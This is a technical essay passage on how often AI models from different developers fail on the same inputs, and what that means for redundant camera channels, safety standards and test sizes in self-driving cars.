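These results are close to the roughly three effective voters among Bugaud's 17 vision-language models. In Kohli's panel, five judges averaged 1.96 effective voters, and adding the other four raised this by about 0.2. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered it to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models.

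Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority views. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Why pairs do not determine the whole

The effective number describes how reliable an average is. A car that brakes when any channel reports a pedestrian fails to brake for one only when all channels miss it, and pairwise correlations can't determine how often that happens.

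Suppose three channels each miss 1% of pedestrians, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5. Out of a million pedestrians, each channel misses 10,000, and each pair has 5,050 misses in common. Both columns of the next table fit these figures exactly.

| Per million pedestrians | Third channel helps most | Third channel helps least |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one channel misses | 0 | 14,850 |
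| Exactly two miss | 14,850 | 0 |
| All three miss | 100 | 5,050 |

Adding a third channel removes 98% of the pair's joint misses in the left-hand column but none in the right-hand column, where the third channel misses every pedestrian that the other two both miss. An engineer who has tested only pairs can't tell which case applies.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared the two kinds of measurement on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1%). To predict this rate from pairs alone, Chen used a bell-curve model in which each language model has a hidden score for each problem and fails if the score falls below a threshold. Chen set the thresholds to match each language model's accuracy, and the correlations between scores to match how often each pair failed together.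 In this simulation, all 67 failed together on only 2.3% of problems.

The gap comes from just 17 problems. Chen also had to lower the correlations slightly to make them mathematically consistent, which may exaggerate the gap. Some of the 17 could be due to errors in the reference answers or the automatic grading, since the leading models of 2026 can solve much harder problems. A wrong reference answer makes every model appear to fail, as a wrong label does for detectors.

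The gap also grew with the number of models. In a simpler version of the prediction with one average correlation, the observed rate matched the prediction for two models but was about 2.5 times as high for all 67. Chen explains this with a small set of inputs on which every model fails. If such inputs make up a share π of the total, and each of m models fails independently on a share a of the rest, then

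share on which all fail = π + (1 − π) × aᵐ.

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose that every camera backbone misses the same 0.1% of pedestrians, and that each channel independently misses 0.9% of the rest.

| Channels | All miss, per million pedestrians | All would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,991 | 9,991 |
| 2 | 1,081 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,001 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | Practically 0 |

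The second channel prevents 8,910 misses per million pedestrians, and the next eight together prevent only 81. The error correlation between any two channels is only 0.1, so ten channels count as 5.3 independent ones under the formula for effective voters. A panel can therefore look diverse under that formula even when a third developer would add almost nothing.

The coding agents tested by Ron and colleagues show a similar error floor. The worst single program failed on 10,469 of a million inputs, while no majority vote of three programs failed on more than 419. But at least 5% of the trios failed on exactly 419, probably because two or more programs in each trio shared the same fault.

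The form of the question also affects how often all models fail. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of these questions, all models failed on 10 of 79. With many models and four options, one model will often be right by luck. Likewise, a large set of detectors with many false alarms could appear to detect a pedestrian whom none of them had recognised.

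More models can still help if the system can identify which one is right. The best single model was wrong on 16.4% of the mathematics problems, and at least one other model was right on about two thirds of those. A simple vote often loses these correct answers. Across all 455 trios from a smaller set of 15 models, majority voting was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, voting among three different models beat voting among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. A third backbone therefore has to be about as good as the first two to help in a two-out-of-three vote.

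### Programs written by twelve models

Nogueira and colleagues ran a modern version of Knight and Leveson's software experiment with twelve models from six developers. The models wrote programs in five languages, in response to three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson required each program to pass an acceptance test. The remaining programs failed on the same tests more often than they would have if their failures were independent, by an average of 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases.

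The average program had an 88% chance of passing every test for its problem. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. Voting with three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if programs failed independently, and voting with five achieved almost the same share, so the extra two did little to overcome the shared failures.

Choosing the right models helped more than adding programs. Combinations of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures were least related, achieved 59% of the possible improvement with three programs and 69% with five. Changing the programming language helped slightly, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. The most reliable pair of models reached 97% reliability, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone.

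In this experiment, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of what Goel and colleagues found. Weaker models often shared simple faults that the strongest avoided, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't always make errors more alike. The effect may depend on whether the remaining errors come from common slips or from problems that are hard for every model.

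The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that counting joint failures can miss shared faults. In one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the grid's size, instead of where the values lay. Similarly, two camera channels with the same weakness could miss different pedestrians in a test, then miss the same pedestrian on the road.

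### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects that "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement an analyst expects from independent models. Kim's and Goel's groups based their expectations mainly on chance and overall accuracy. This leaves out the shared difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where some inputs are harder for all models, so even unrelated models fail together more often than chance and accuracy predict.

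Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

Φ(a_i × θ_j + d_i),

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the question is, a_i is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They subtracted these probabilities from the actual results and correlated what was left. When they gave every question the same difficulty, the models remained strongly correlated. When they let difficulty vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

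The result also depends on which models the analyst includes, because the method infers difficulty from their answers. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, their errors appeared almost unrelated, because the method classed any question they all failed as hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, some of which answered such questions correctly. The method therefore can't distinguish a blind spot shared by every model in a study from a hard question.

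On HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or so similar that the similarity could not be detected in the data. On HuggingFace, some correlation remained, and the models formed two groups that matched their origins better than their skills. This suggests that shared development causes some shared errors.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in pairs. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than this predicted. However, the calculation doesn't adjust for how many models get each question wrong, so difficulty could still explain part of the excess.

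The objection matters for claims about causes, but it doesn't make any system safer. In the earlier example with easy and hard images, both channels missed the same 829 pedestrians in a million, and the car fails to brake for them however an analyst explains the misses. An analyst who ignores difficulty expects 100 joint misses and reports an excess of 729, while one who accounts for it expects 829 and reports no excess.

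The cause of a shared error affects what a vehicle maker should add next. If the channels miss wheelchair users because their developers trained on similar web images, a backbone trained on different images could help. But Ghanem (2026) notes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that switching vendors mainly changes the training procedure and often leaves much of the training data the same. If the channels miss a pedestrian because the image is almost black, a tenth camera backbone will probably miss that person too, and the maker would do better to add a lidar.

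## Do the same unusual or hostile images defeat both backbones?

Two camera channels may both miss a pedestrian because the image is almost black and simply too hard, or because both backbones learned to treat people in bulky costumes as statues. A developer with different data or a different training objective might avoid the learned error.

An engineer can check whether a failure comes from missing information in the image or from what the network had learned by showing the image to people, running a differently trained network on it, or training the failing network on labelled examples of the same kind and testing it on new ones. If any of these succeeds, the image contains enough information and the network's learning is at fault, but if none does, the cause remains uncertain. Most measurements of shared errors use ordinary photographs and mix both causes, while redundancy matters most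 on rare images.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) used Meta's DINOv2 as a reference to find blind spots in OpenAI's CLIP. The researchers collected "CLIP-blind pairs", which are pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their CLIP vectors but below 0.6 between their DINOv2 vectors. They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so the pictures are not inherently hard.

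The researchers sorted the confusions into nine visual patterns and built a second test with 15 pairs per pattern. A model passes a pair only if it matches both images to the right captions, which would happen 25% of the time if it guessed separately for each image. The table shows the percentage of pairs passed.

| Visual pattern | CLIP (OpenAI) | SigLIP (Google) | DFN (Apple) | MetaCLIP (Meta) |
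|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13 | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Presence of a specific feature | 13 | 20 | 27 | 13 |
| State and condition | 20 | 53 | 73 | 60 |
| Quantity and count | 20 | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| Position and relations | 13 | 20 | 27 | 7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53 | 67 | 67 | 53 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 20 | 40 | 47 | 27 |
| Text | 7 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 13 | 53 | 53 | 33 |
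| All pairs | 19 | 38 | 39 | 25 |

OpenAI's score is low partly because the pairs were chosen to defeat the original CLIP, as *un²CLIP* (2025) points out, so the other columns are more informative. Google's and Apple's models tend to have trouble with the same patterns, with a correlation of about 0.89 between their scores across the nine rows. They fail on 84 and 82 of the 135 pairs, so they must both fail on at least 31 (23%) and may both fail on as many as 82. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they are wrong 18.0% and 16.6% of the time, so they can't both be wrong on more than 16.6%. The tests differ in form, but joint failures appear to be more common on the blind pairs, and people's high scores suggest that the cause of these failures is mostly learned.

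Larger networks and more data helped with only two patterns, colour and state. EVA02, a CLIP-type model with 5 billion parameters, passed 33% of pairs, fewer than the SigLIP model with 0.9 billion. Higher image resolution didn't help SigLIP or DFN. All these models are older than SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, so a buyer would need to repeat the test on those two.

Some of the differences between developers may come from the text networks, which a camera channel doesn't use. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, changed an object, colour or number in the captions but kept the images the same. OpenAI's larger CLIP model preferred the original caption 87% of the time, compared with 46 to 54% for three SigLIP models and 65% for a SigLIP 2 model. SigLIP is therefore worse than CLIP at rejecting a false caption, although it passes twice as many blind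 pairs.

The results favour pairing a caption-trained backbone with one from the DINO family, but they don't show how much this would help. DINOv2 separates every blind pair because the researchers chose only pairs that it separates. A search in the other direction would find images that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP and DINO and found different groupings in each.

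Engineers can also use DINOv2 to reduce CLIP's errors. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that aligning three CLIP models with DINOv2 raised their scores by 2 to 3 percentage points. The largest gain was from 17 to 21 of 135 pairs. Other kinds of further training also raised CLIP-type models' scores in *un²CLIP* and *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), which supports the idea that CLIP's errors are learned. But if a vehicle maker aligns channel A's backbone with DINOv2 and uses DINOv2 in channel B, the two backbones become less different.

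### Failures that may arise after the backbone

Many encoders share failures on a newer test from *Same Space or Not* (2026). Each of its 1,000 questions shows four views, one of which contradicts the others, and the encoder's answer is the view whose features are least like the rest. Nine of OpenAI's CLIP encoders and four separate vision transformers scored 19 to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When the contradiction was a swap, they scored 5 to 10%, so any two of them must have both failed on at least 80% of those questions.

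The encoders may still have captured the swap. The picking rule uses no trained head, and a change of camera angle may alter the features more than a swap does. The complete Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models got cube counts wrong that small trained networks recovered from their encoders, and a trained head might likewise detect the swap here.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* gives more direct evidence of failures after the encoder. Blurring the part of the image that mattered to the question tended to have little effect on six vision-language models' answers on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 within a family and 0.37 between families. On 83 samples where Qwen3-VL's answer barely changed, simple classifiers trained on each model's encoder features distinguished blurred images from clear ones with 72 to 79% accuracy, but the models' most likely answer changed on only 2 to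 11% of those samples.

Detecting that an image is blurred is easier than reading the blurred content, so the encoders may be partly responsible for the failures. But when two complete systems fail on the same unusual image, an engineer can't assume that the backbones are the common cause.

### Weather, blur and unfamiliar distortions

Fog, noise and blur are no longer unusual inputs for backbones trained on web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found such pictures in LAION's data, so for *LAION-C* they designed six artificial distortions unlikely to appear on the web. One rebuilds a photograph from small tiles of other pictures, and another redraws it as short vertical lines. Each distortion has five strengths. The researchers had 58 models and 19 people sort the images into 16 classes.

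Two of the models began as CLIP networks, one trained by OpenAI and the other trained on LAION's public data, and both were then trained further on ImageNet labels. The table gives their accuracy on images with four distortions, averaged over all strengths. The third column gives the LAION network's accuracy after further training on other images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | OpenAI network | LAION network | LAION network after training on the distortions | Average person |
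|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 52.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 49.8% | 51.2% | 93.6% | 43.6% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 68.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% | 71.0% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% | 53.1% |

Before distortion, the LAION network was right on 99.8% of images, so the two networks could both fail on at most 0.2%. On mosaics, they must both fail on at least 2.2%, and would both fail on 26% if their errors were independent. Joint failures therefore become much more common even if the errors don't become more strongly related. Li and colleagues measured error consistency only between models and people, so their results don't show whether the two networks' errors become more strongly related.

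Training on the distortions removed most of these failures, so most were learned. At the strongest level of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. On the strongest mosaics it rose only from 14.7% to 47.7%, so some of those images may contain too little information for any network. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network uses cues that people would not, and think that models sometimes recognise a heavily covered object from the background. A channel that infers a pedestrian from the crossing would pass such a test without detecting the person.

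Whether people can recognize a distorted image is an unreliable guide to whether a network can. People correctly identified only 43.6% of the vertical-line images, while the retrained network identified 93.6%. The best models now match or beat the best human observer on average, but models and people often fail on different images (kappa of at most about 0.45). A safety engineer who picks test images by eye could miss the ones that both channels get wrong.

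Error consistency measured under one condition may not hold under another. The errors of an ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained on repainted photographs were far more diverse on edge drawings than on silhouettes, so a buyer who tested the pair only on edge drawings would have overestimated their diversity on silhouettes.

Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that rare conditions can dominate the joint failure rate even when errors are independent within each condition. Suppose that each channel misses 0.1% of pedestrians in normal conditions and 50% in a kind of fog that affects one pedestrian in a thousand. Each channel then misses about 1,500 pedestrians in a million, and the product rule predicts about two joint misses. The actual number is about 251, of which 250 are in the fog.

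A vehicle maker can check whether the same conditions make both backbones fail by sorting its recorded drives by condition and counting the people both channels miss in each group. If fog or darkness causes most of these misses, it can train one channel on more labelled examples and test it on new drives. If the misses remain, the camera probably isn't capturing enough of the person.

### Images altered to mislead a network

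Adversarial images, which are altered to mislead a network, are the clearest case of a learned weakness. The alteration is often too small for people to notice, so a network that misses a pedestrian who is still plainly visible has failed because of what it learned. If the same image also misleads another network, the two share at least part of that weakness.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured this for 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy. They counted only images that both networks in a pair had first classified correctly. Their scores appear to be natural logarithms of percentages, which would give these typical rates:

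| Difference between the networks | Altered images that also mislead the other network |
|---|---|
| Random start | 67–69% |
| Training method, same architecture | 26–31% |
| Architecture | 15% |

Ordinary errors overlap more. In experiments by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, when a ResNet-50 got an ordinary photograph wrong, a second ResNet-50 was also wrong 83% of the time and a vision transformer 73% of the time. The gap between 73% and 15% suggests that networks with different architectures share fewer adversarial weaknesses than ordinary errors. Part of the gap arises because ordinary errors include ambiguous and mislabelled photographs, which Hwang and colleagues' method mostly excludes.

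The 15% figure should not reassure a buyer of two current backbones. Nearly all current backbones are vision transformers, and Hwang and colleagues found that plain vision transformers formed a cluster with similar weaknesses. The 69 classifiers were also trained on ImageNet rather than on developers' own web-scale data. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that attackers can make alterations that mislead CLIP-type models across different networks, datasets and tasks.

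When two networks share adversarial weaknesses, averaging their outputs tends to reduce errors on ordinary images less, but the link is weak. Across all 2,346 pairs, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.32 between the transfer score and the reduction in errors. That accounts for only about 10% of the variation, so testing two networks on adversarial images can't replace counting how often both fail on ordinary ones.

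### Does similarity predict shared weaknesses?

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) suggests, but does not test, that adversarial images should mislead more networks if networks converge on one representation. However, a similarity score could fail to predict such shared weaknesses. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks whose features differ by an invertible linear map, which the second network's head undoes. The networks give the same output for every image, so any adversarial image that misleads one also misleads the other, even if their CKA is low.

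Gupta and colleagues also trained ten small networks that differed only in their random initialization. Images altered to mislead one network misled the others about as often, or slightly less. Changes made directly to one network's internal features mostly did not mislead the others. The first result matters more for a camera channel, because someone who alters a scene changes the image that both channels receive.

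Direct tests of CKA have given mixed results. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared many convolutional networks and could predict the success of some types of transferred attack with over 90% accuracy. But the results varied across subsets of the data, and Klause and Bunzel warn against generalising. Their similarity scores all lay between 0.32 and 0.57, a narrow range for testing whether very similar networks share more weaknesses.

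A vehicle maker worried about tampering therefore has to test both finished channels on the same altered images. If it then trains both channels to resist such images, it should recount how often both miss the same object in ordinary images, because the networks Qian and colleagues examined after such training made unusually similar decisions.

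## How much credit can a safety argument give to a second developer?

Before a vehicle maker puts a car with two camera channels on the road, it has to argue in writing, with evidence, that the car is safe enough. If each channel misses 1% of pedestrians, the maker can claim that the pair misses at most 1% with no credit for the second channel, or 0.01% with full credit for independence. The maker has to justify a figure within this hundredfold range.

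### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a maker to support a claim of independence with an analysis of dependent failures. Engineers look for single causes that could disable both channels and for failures that could spread from one to the other. The standard grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Through ASIL decomposition, the maker can divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and develop each to a lower level. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found no other way to lower the level of a learned component after the maker has assessed the hazards. It recommends that redundant components have different models, training data and development teams.

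Two backbones from different developers would pass that checklist on paper, even if one had been the teacher model for the other. An engineer analysing dependent failures should therefore list shared web images, filters and teacher models as possible common causes, along with a shared power supply.

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers learned components in more detail. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. The report lists eight sources of diversity, including different teams, different training data, separate labelling rules and different sensing. The list doesn't mention whether the channels share pretraining or a teacher model. "Different training data" comes closest, but a maker could claim it after fine-tuning the two channels on different road scenes, whatever their backbones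 had in common.

The same clause describes N-version programming as training several models independently so that they are unlikely to fail on the same test cases. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment rejected that assumption for ordinary programs. The clause is stricter about safety arguments that rely on redundancy, advising makers to demonstrate through simulation that the redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Finite testing can't rule out such failures, but it can put an upper limit on how often they occur.

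ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the redundancy patterns of TR 5469 to cars. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on what makes a product acceptably safe, so each project needs its own safety argument. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the risk target for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this assumption doesn't hold for level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can hand control back to a person. Makers of these cars have to work out for themselves how often two camera channels can be allowed to fail together.

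The American standard UL 4600, whose third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), addresses the safety argument itself. Its scope, as listed on GlobalSpec, includes the effects of incomplete or biased training data, so it would cover a gap shared by two developers' web images. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the standard as technology neutral. The standard covers the validation of learned functions without prescribing how to build them.

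A newer specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes part 1 as requirements for use with existing safety standards. The British body's proposal, BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, describes part 2 as guidance. Both scopes cover risk factors and architectures in general terms and don't mention pretrained models. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on 11 April 2026.

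### The beta factor

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, has a simple way to put common causes into a calculation. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that hit every channel at once. If each of two channels fails at rate p, then

joint failure rate ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)².

With p = 1% and β = 10%, shared causes contribute 0.1% and coincidence adds 0.008%, so the channels fail together on about 0.11% of inputs. An error correlation of 0.1 gives almost the same result. When failures are rare, β and the error correlation are nearly interchangeable.

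It is difficult to find a value of β for two neural networks. The estimation method in IEC 61508 covers hardware-related common causes. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, starts from a related method and notes that the method was designed for physical components, with minimal consideration of software. The study's example assumes identical software in the redundant units and expects common causes to account for a significant portion of software failures. Two backbones from different developers lie somewhere between identical and independent software, and no published table of β values shows where they fall.

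With three or more channels, a single β also leaves out failures shared by some channels but not all. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) finds the single-β model unsatisfactory for large digital control systems for this reason, and uses one that includes these partial common-cause failures.

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for self-driving cars in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*. They model a car with three channels that vote, and divide the failure rate between failures of individual channels and common causes that disable two or all three. If two failed channels produce the same unsafe output, they can outvote the working one. The analyst has to supply the split between individual and common causes, so the model can be used to calculate how much a car's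 safety depends on that split, but not to estimate it for DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

### From error correlation to joint failures

A maker that has measured the correlation r between two channels' errors can calculate the probability that both fail together. If each channel fails with probability p, that probability is exactly p² + r × p × (1 − p). The table uses p = 1%.

| Error correlation | Both channels miss | Per million pedestrians | Share of A's misses that B catches |
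|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 | 99.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 199 | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1,090 | 89.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 5,050 | 49.5% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the pair misses eleven times as many pedestrians as the product rule predicts, but only about a ninth as many as one channel alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the second channel only halves the misses.

A published value of r measured at a much higher error rate can be far too high or far too low for a channel that fails on 1% of pedestrians or fewer. For example, vision-language models from different families had an average error correlation of 0.53 on general questions about images, but they were wrong on about 20% of those questions.

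Two earlier examples, the bell-curve model and the shared blind spot, show why. In the first, the two networks' scores for pedestrians have a correlation of 0.57, and a better channel misses only pedestrians with lower scores. In the second, both channels always miss the same 0.1% of pedestrians, and a better channel misses fewer of the others.

| Each channel's failure rate | Error correlation if scores are correlated | Error correlation if both share a blind spot |
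|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

As the channels improve, the correlation falls in the first model and rises in the second. In the second model, an engineer who measured a correlation of 0.004 at a 20% error rate would think the networks were practically independent, but half of each network's misses would be shared once each failed on only 0.2% of pedestrians. In the first model, joint misses go from 2.4 times as common as under independence at a 20% failure rate to about 50 times as common at 0.2%, even though the correlation falls.

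In experiments with small networks, Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were, and found that the correlation differed greatly between groups. For networks with different data, architectures and starting weights, the correlation on small colour photographs was 0.65 overall, 0.23 in the most uncertain group and 0.99 in the most confident one. The confident groups probably contain few errors, so their figures are unreliable, and two confident networks will usually have given the same answer. But a confident shared error is the hardest kind for a car to detect, because neither channel reports high uncertainty.

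### Testing the pair directly

The maker can avoid estimating r by running both finished channels on the same scenes and counting how often both fail. If the true joint failure rate were 0.01%, the chance of seeing no joint failure in n independent scenes would be 0.9999ⁿ. This drops to 5% at n = 29,956. About 30,000 scenes without a joint failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.01%. The same claim requires about 47,000 scenes if one joint failure occurs and about 63,000 if two occur.

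A pair that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. Even if its true rate is 0.005%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 scenes without a joint failure. At 0.001%, the chance is 74%. The maker should choose the number of scenes and the number of permitted failures before testing, because adding scenes until the result looks good would make the 95% confidence level meaningless.

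Collecting 30,000 independent scenes is also harder than recording 30,000 pictures. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records that many in 17 minutes, but consecutive pictures show the same pedestrians in the same light. In their most favourable calculation, Gottschalk and colleagues count one picture for every ten metres driven. At that spacing, 30,000 pictures would take 300 kilometres of driving, even if every picture contained a pedestrian. Pictures from one sunny afternoon in one town still wouldn't represent the places and weather in which the car will drive.

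Even a good random sample gives little information about rare groups. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, 30,000 scenes with one pedestrian each contain about 30 wheelchair users. If the channels never miss the same wheelchair user, the maker can conclude only that they jointly miss fewer than about 10% of them. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests testing rare but dangerous events more often than they occur on the road. With 3,000 scenes of wheelchair users and no joint miss, the limit for that group falls to 0.1%. The maker then has to report the group separately or weight it by its real frequency, because overrepresenting it makes the test set's raw failure rate different from the rate on the road.

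### How correlation uses up the saving in test data

If the two channels were independent, about 370 scenes for each channel could replace the 30,000 for the pair. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how large this saving would be for fatal accidents, and how much of it remains when the channels' errors are correlated.

They started from German traffic in 2019, when 4.0 people died per billion kilometres. In the most favourable version of their calculation, a self-driving car must be ten times as safe as that, and perception errors may account for half of the permitted risk. With one picture every ten metres, a direct test at 95% confidence needs 1.5 trillion labelled pictures. Labelling them would cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output that year.

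| Perception system | Labelled pictures needed, most favourable case |
|---|---|
| Tested directly as a whole | 1.5 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million |
| Three independent channels | 1.5 million |
| Two channels with an error correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion |

If the two channels failed independently, the test would shrink by a factor of almost 29,000. With a correlation of 0.01, it would need to be about 700 times as large as under independence. When failures are this rare, p² is negligible and the joint failure rate is roughly r × p, so the second channel cannot reduce the required data by more than a factor of 1/r. This limit is 100 for a correlation of 0.01, before allowing for separate test sets, and less than 2 for the correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 that the researchers measured.

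The maker could try to prove that the correlation is small enough, but this takes about as much data as the direct test. By the paper's formula, showing that the correlation r is at most 0.01 takes about 27,000 scenes with a one-sided test and 38,000 with a two-sided one. Even with r at 0.01, two channels that each fail on 1% of scenes could fail together on 0.02%, twice the target.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to fail independently by penalising each network for leaning towards the other's wrong answers. On handwritten letters, a mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. Giving five networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit worked better, with an average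 correlation of 0.24 without a penalty. By the 1/r rule, that correlation would still reduce the test data needed only about fourfold.

These were small networks with error rates of roughly 10 to 35%, so their correlations may not hold for rare failures. But the argument about test size doesn't depend on those correlations.

### What evidence could a developer offer?

A maker choosing a second backbone may receive several kinds of evidence from the backbone's developer. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest support for a claim about joint failures.

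| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company name | A separate organisation builds and releases the backbone | Whether the backbone learned from the first developer's model or data |
| Disclosed lineage | Which images, filters and teachers the two backbones are known to share | Overlap in private data, and whether the known overlap causes shared misses |
| Similarity scores | How alike the two backbones' features are on the tested images | Which pedestrians the finished channels miss |
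| Joint errors on a common test set | An upper limit on the joint failure rate for scenes like those in the set | Rare scenes, and people whom the annotators also missed |
| Joint errors on rare scenes | A separate upper limit for each condition in the test | Conditions that nobody thought to include |

Lineage is more useful for ruling out a pair of backbones than for approving one. If a developer discloses that its backbone learned from the maker's first backbone, the maker has good reason to give no credit until it has counted joint errors. Without such a disclosure, the two backbones may still have been trained on some of the same undisclosed web images. Similarity scores also reflect the effects of undisclosed data. A maker with six candidate backbones could use these scores to decide which pairs to test first, but no formula converts a CKA of 0.6 into a joint failure rate.

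Only the last two kinds of evidence give a number that belongs in the safety argument, and a developer can't supply that number alone because it depends on the vehicle maker's heads, cameras and roads. A developer could still help by training a standard detection head on its frozen backbone and publishing the result for every image in a public driving dataset. If several developers did this, buyers could count how often each pair of backbones fails together before signing a contract.

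### The case for some credit, and the case against

A second developer adds some protection even if its network shares all the first one's perceptual weaknesses. The two companies write their own code and release updates on their own schedules. A corrupted weight file, a bug in one company's image processing or a hidden change by an attacker inside one company would normally affect only one channel. A maker can claim credit for this separation against those particular faults, provided the two channels don't share an underlying software library or chip.

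Shared perceptual errors also tend to become less common, though they remain far from rare. In comparisons of vision models and detectors, models from different families usually repeated fewer of each other's errors than closely related models did. For conventional software, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, conclude from two large experiments that a diverse pair of programs fails, on average, ten to a hundred times less often than a single program. If individual failures are very rare, that corresponds to an error correlation between about 0.01 and 0.1. The programs in those experiments had no training data to share, so this range may be optimistic for two backbones.

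However, the next update can invalidate this credit. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorts internet traffic into harmless sessions and attacks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test sessions, it got 784 wrong that it had previously sorted correctly, and these made up nearly half of its about 1,700 errors. They warn that a retrained camera network could stop covering for a particular weakness of the lidar, even while its average performance improves. The same could happen between two camera channels whenever either developer releases a new backbone, and a maker that only checks each channel's accuracy wouldn't notice.

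Diversity also has a drawback in operation. Drago and colleagues note that channels with different software can disagree even when all are working properly. In their three-channel design, a vote without a majority triggers an emergency manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, which is not always safe in traffic. A safety argument that includes the extra pedestrians two camera channels detect must also include their extra false alarms.

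A maker can credit a second channel in proportion to the size of the joint test that the two channels have passed. If each channel misses 1% of pedestrians, a test of 300 independent scenes without a joint miss supports an upper limit of 1% on the joint miss rate, which is no better than one channel alone. With 3,000 such scenes the limit is 0.1%, a tenfold credit, and with 30,000 it is 0.01%. After updating either backbone, the maker has to repeat the test with both channels before claiming the same credit.
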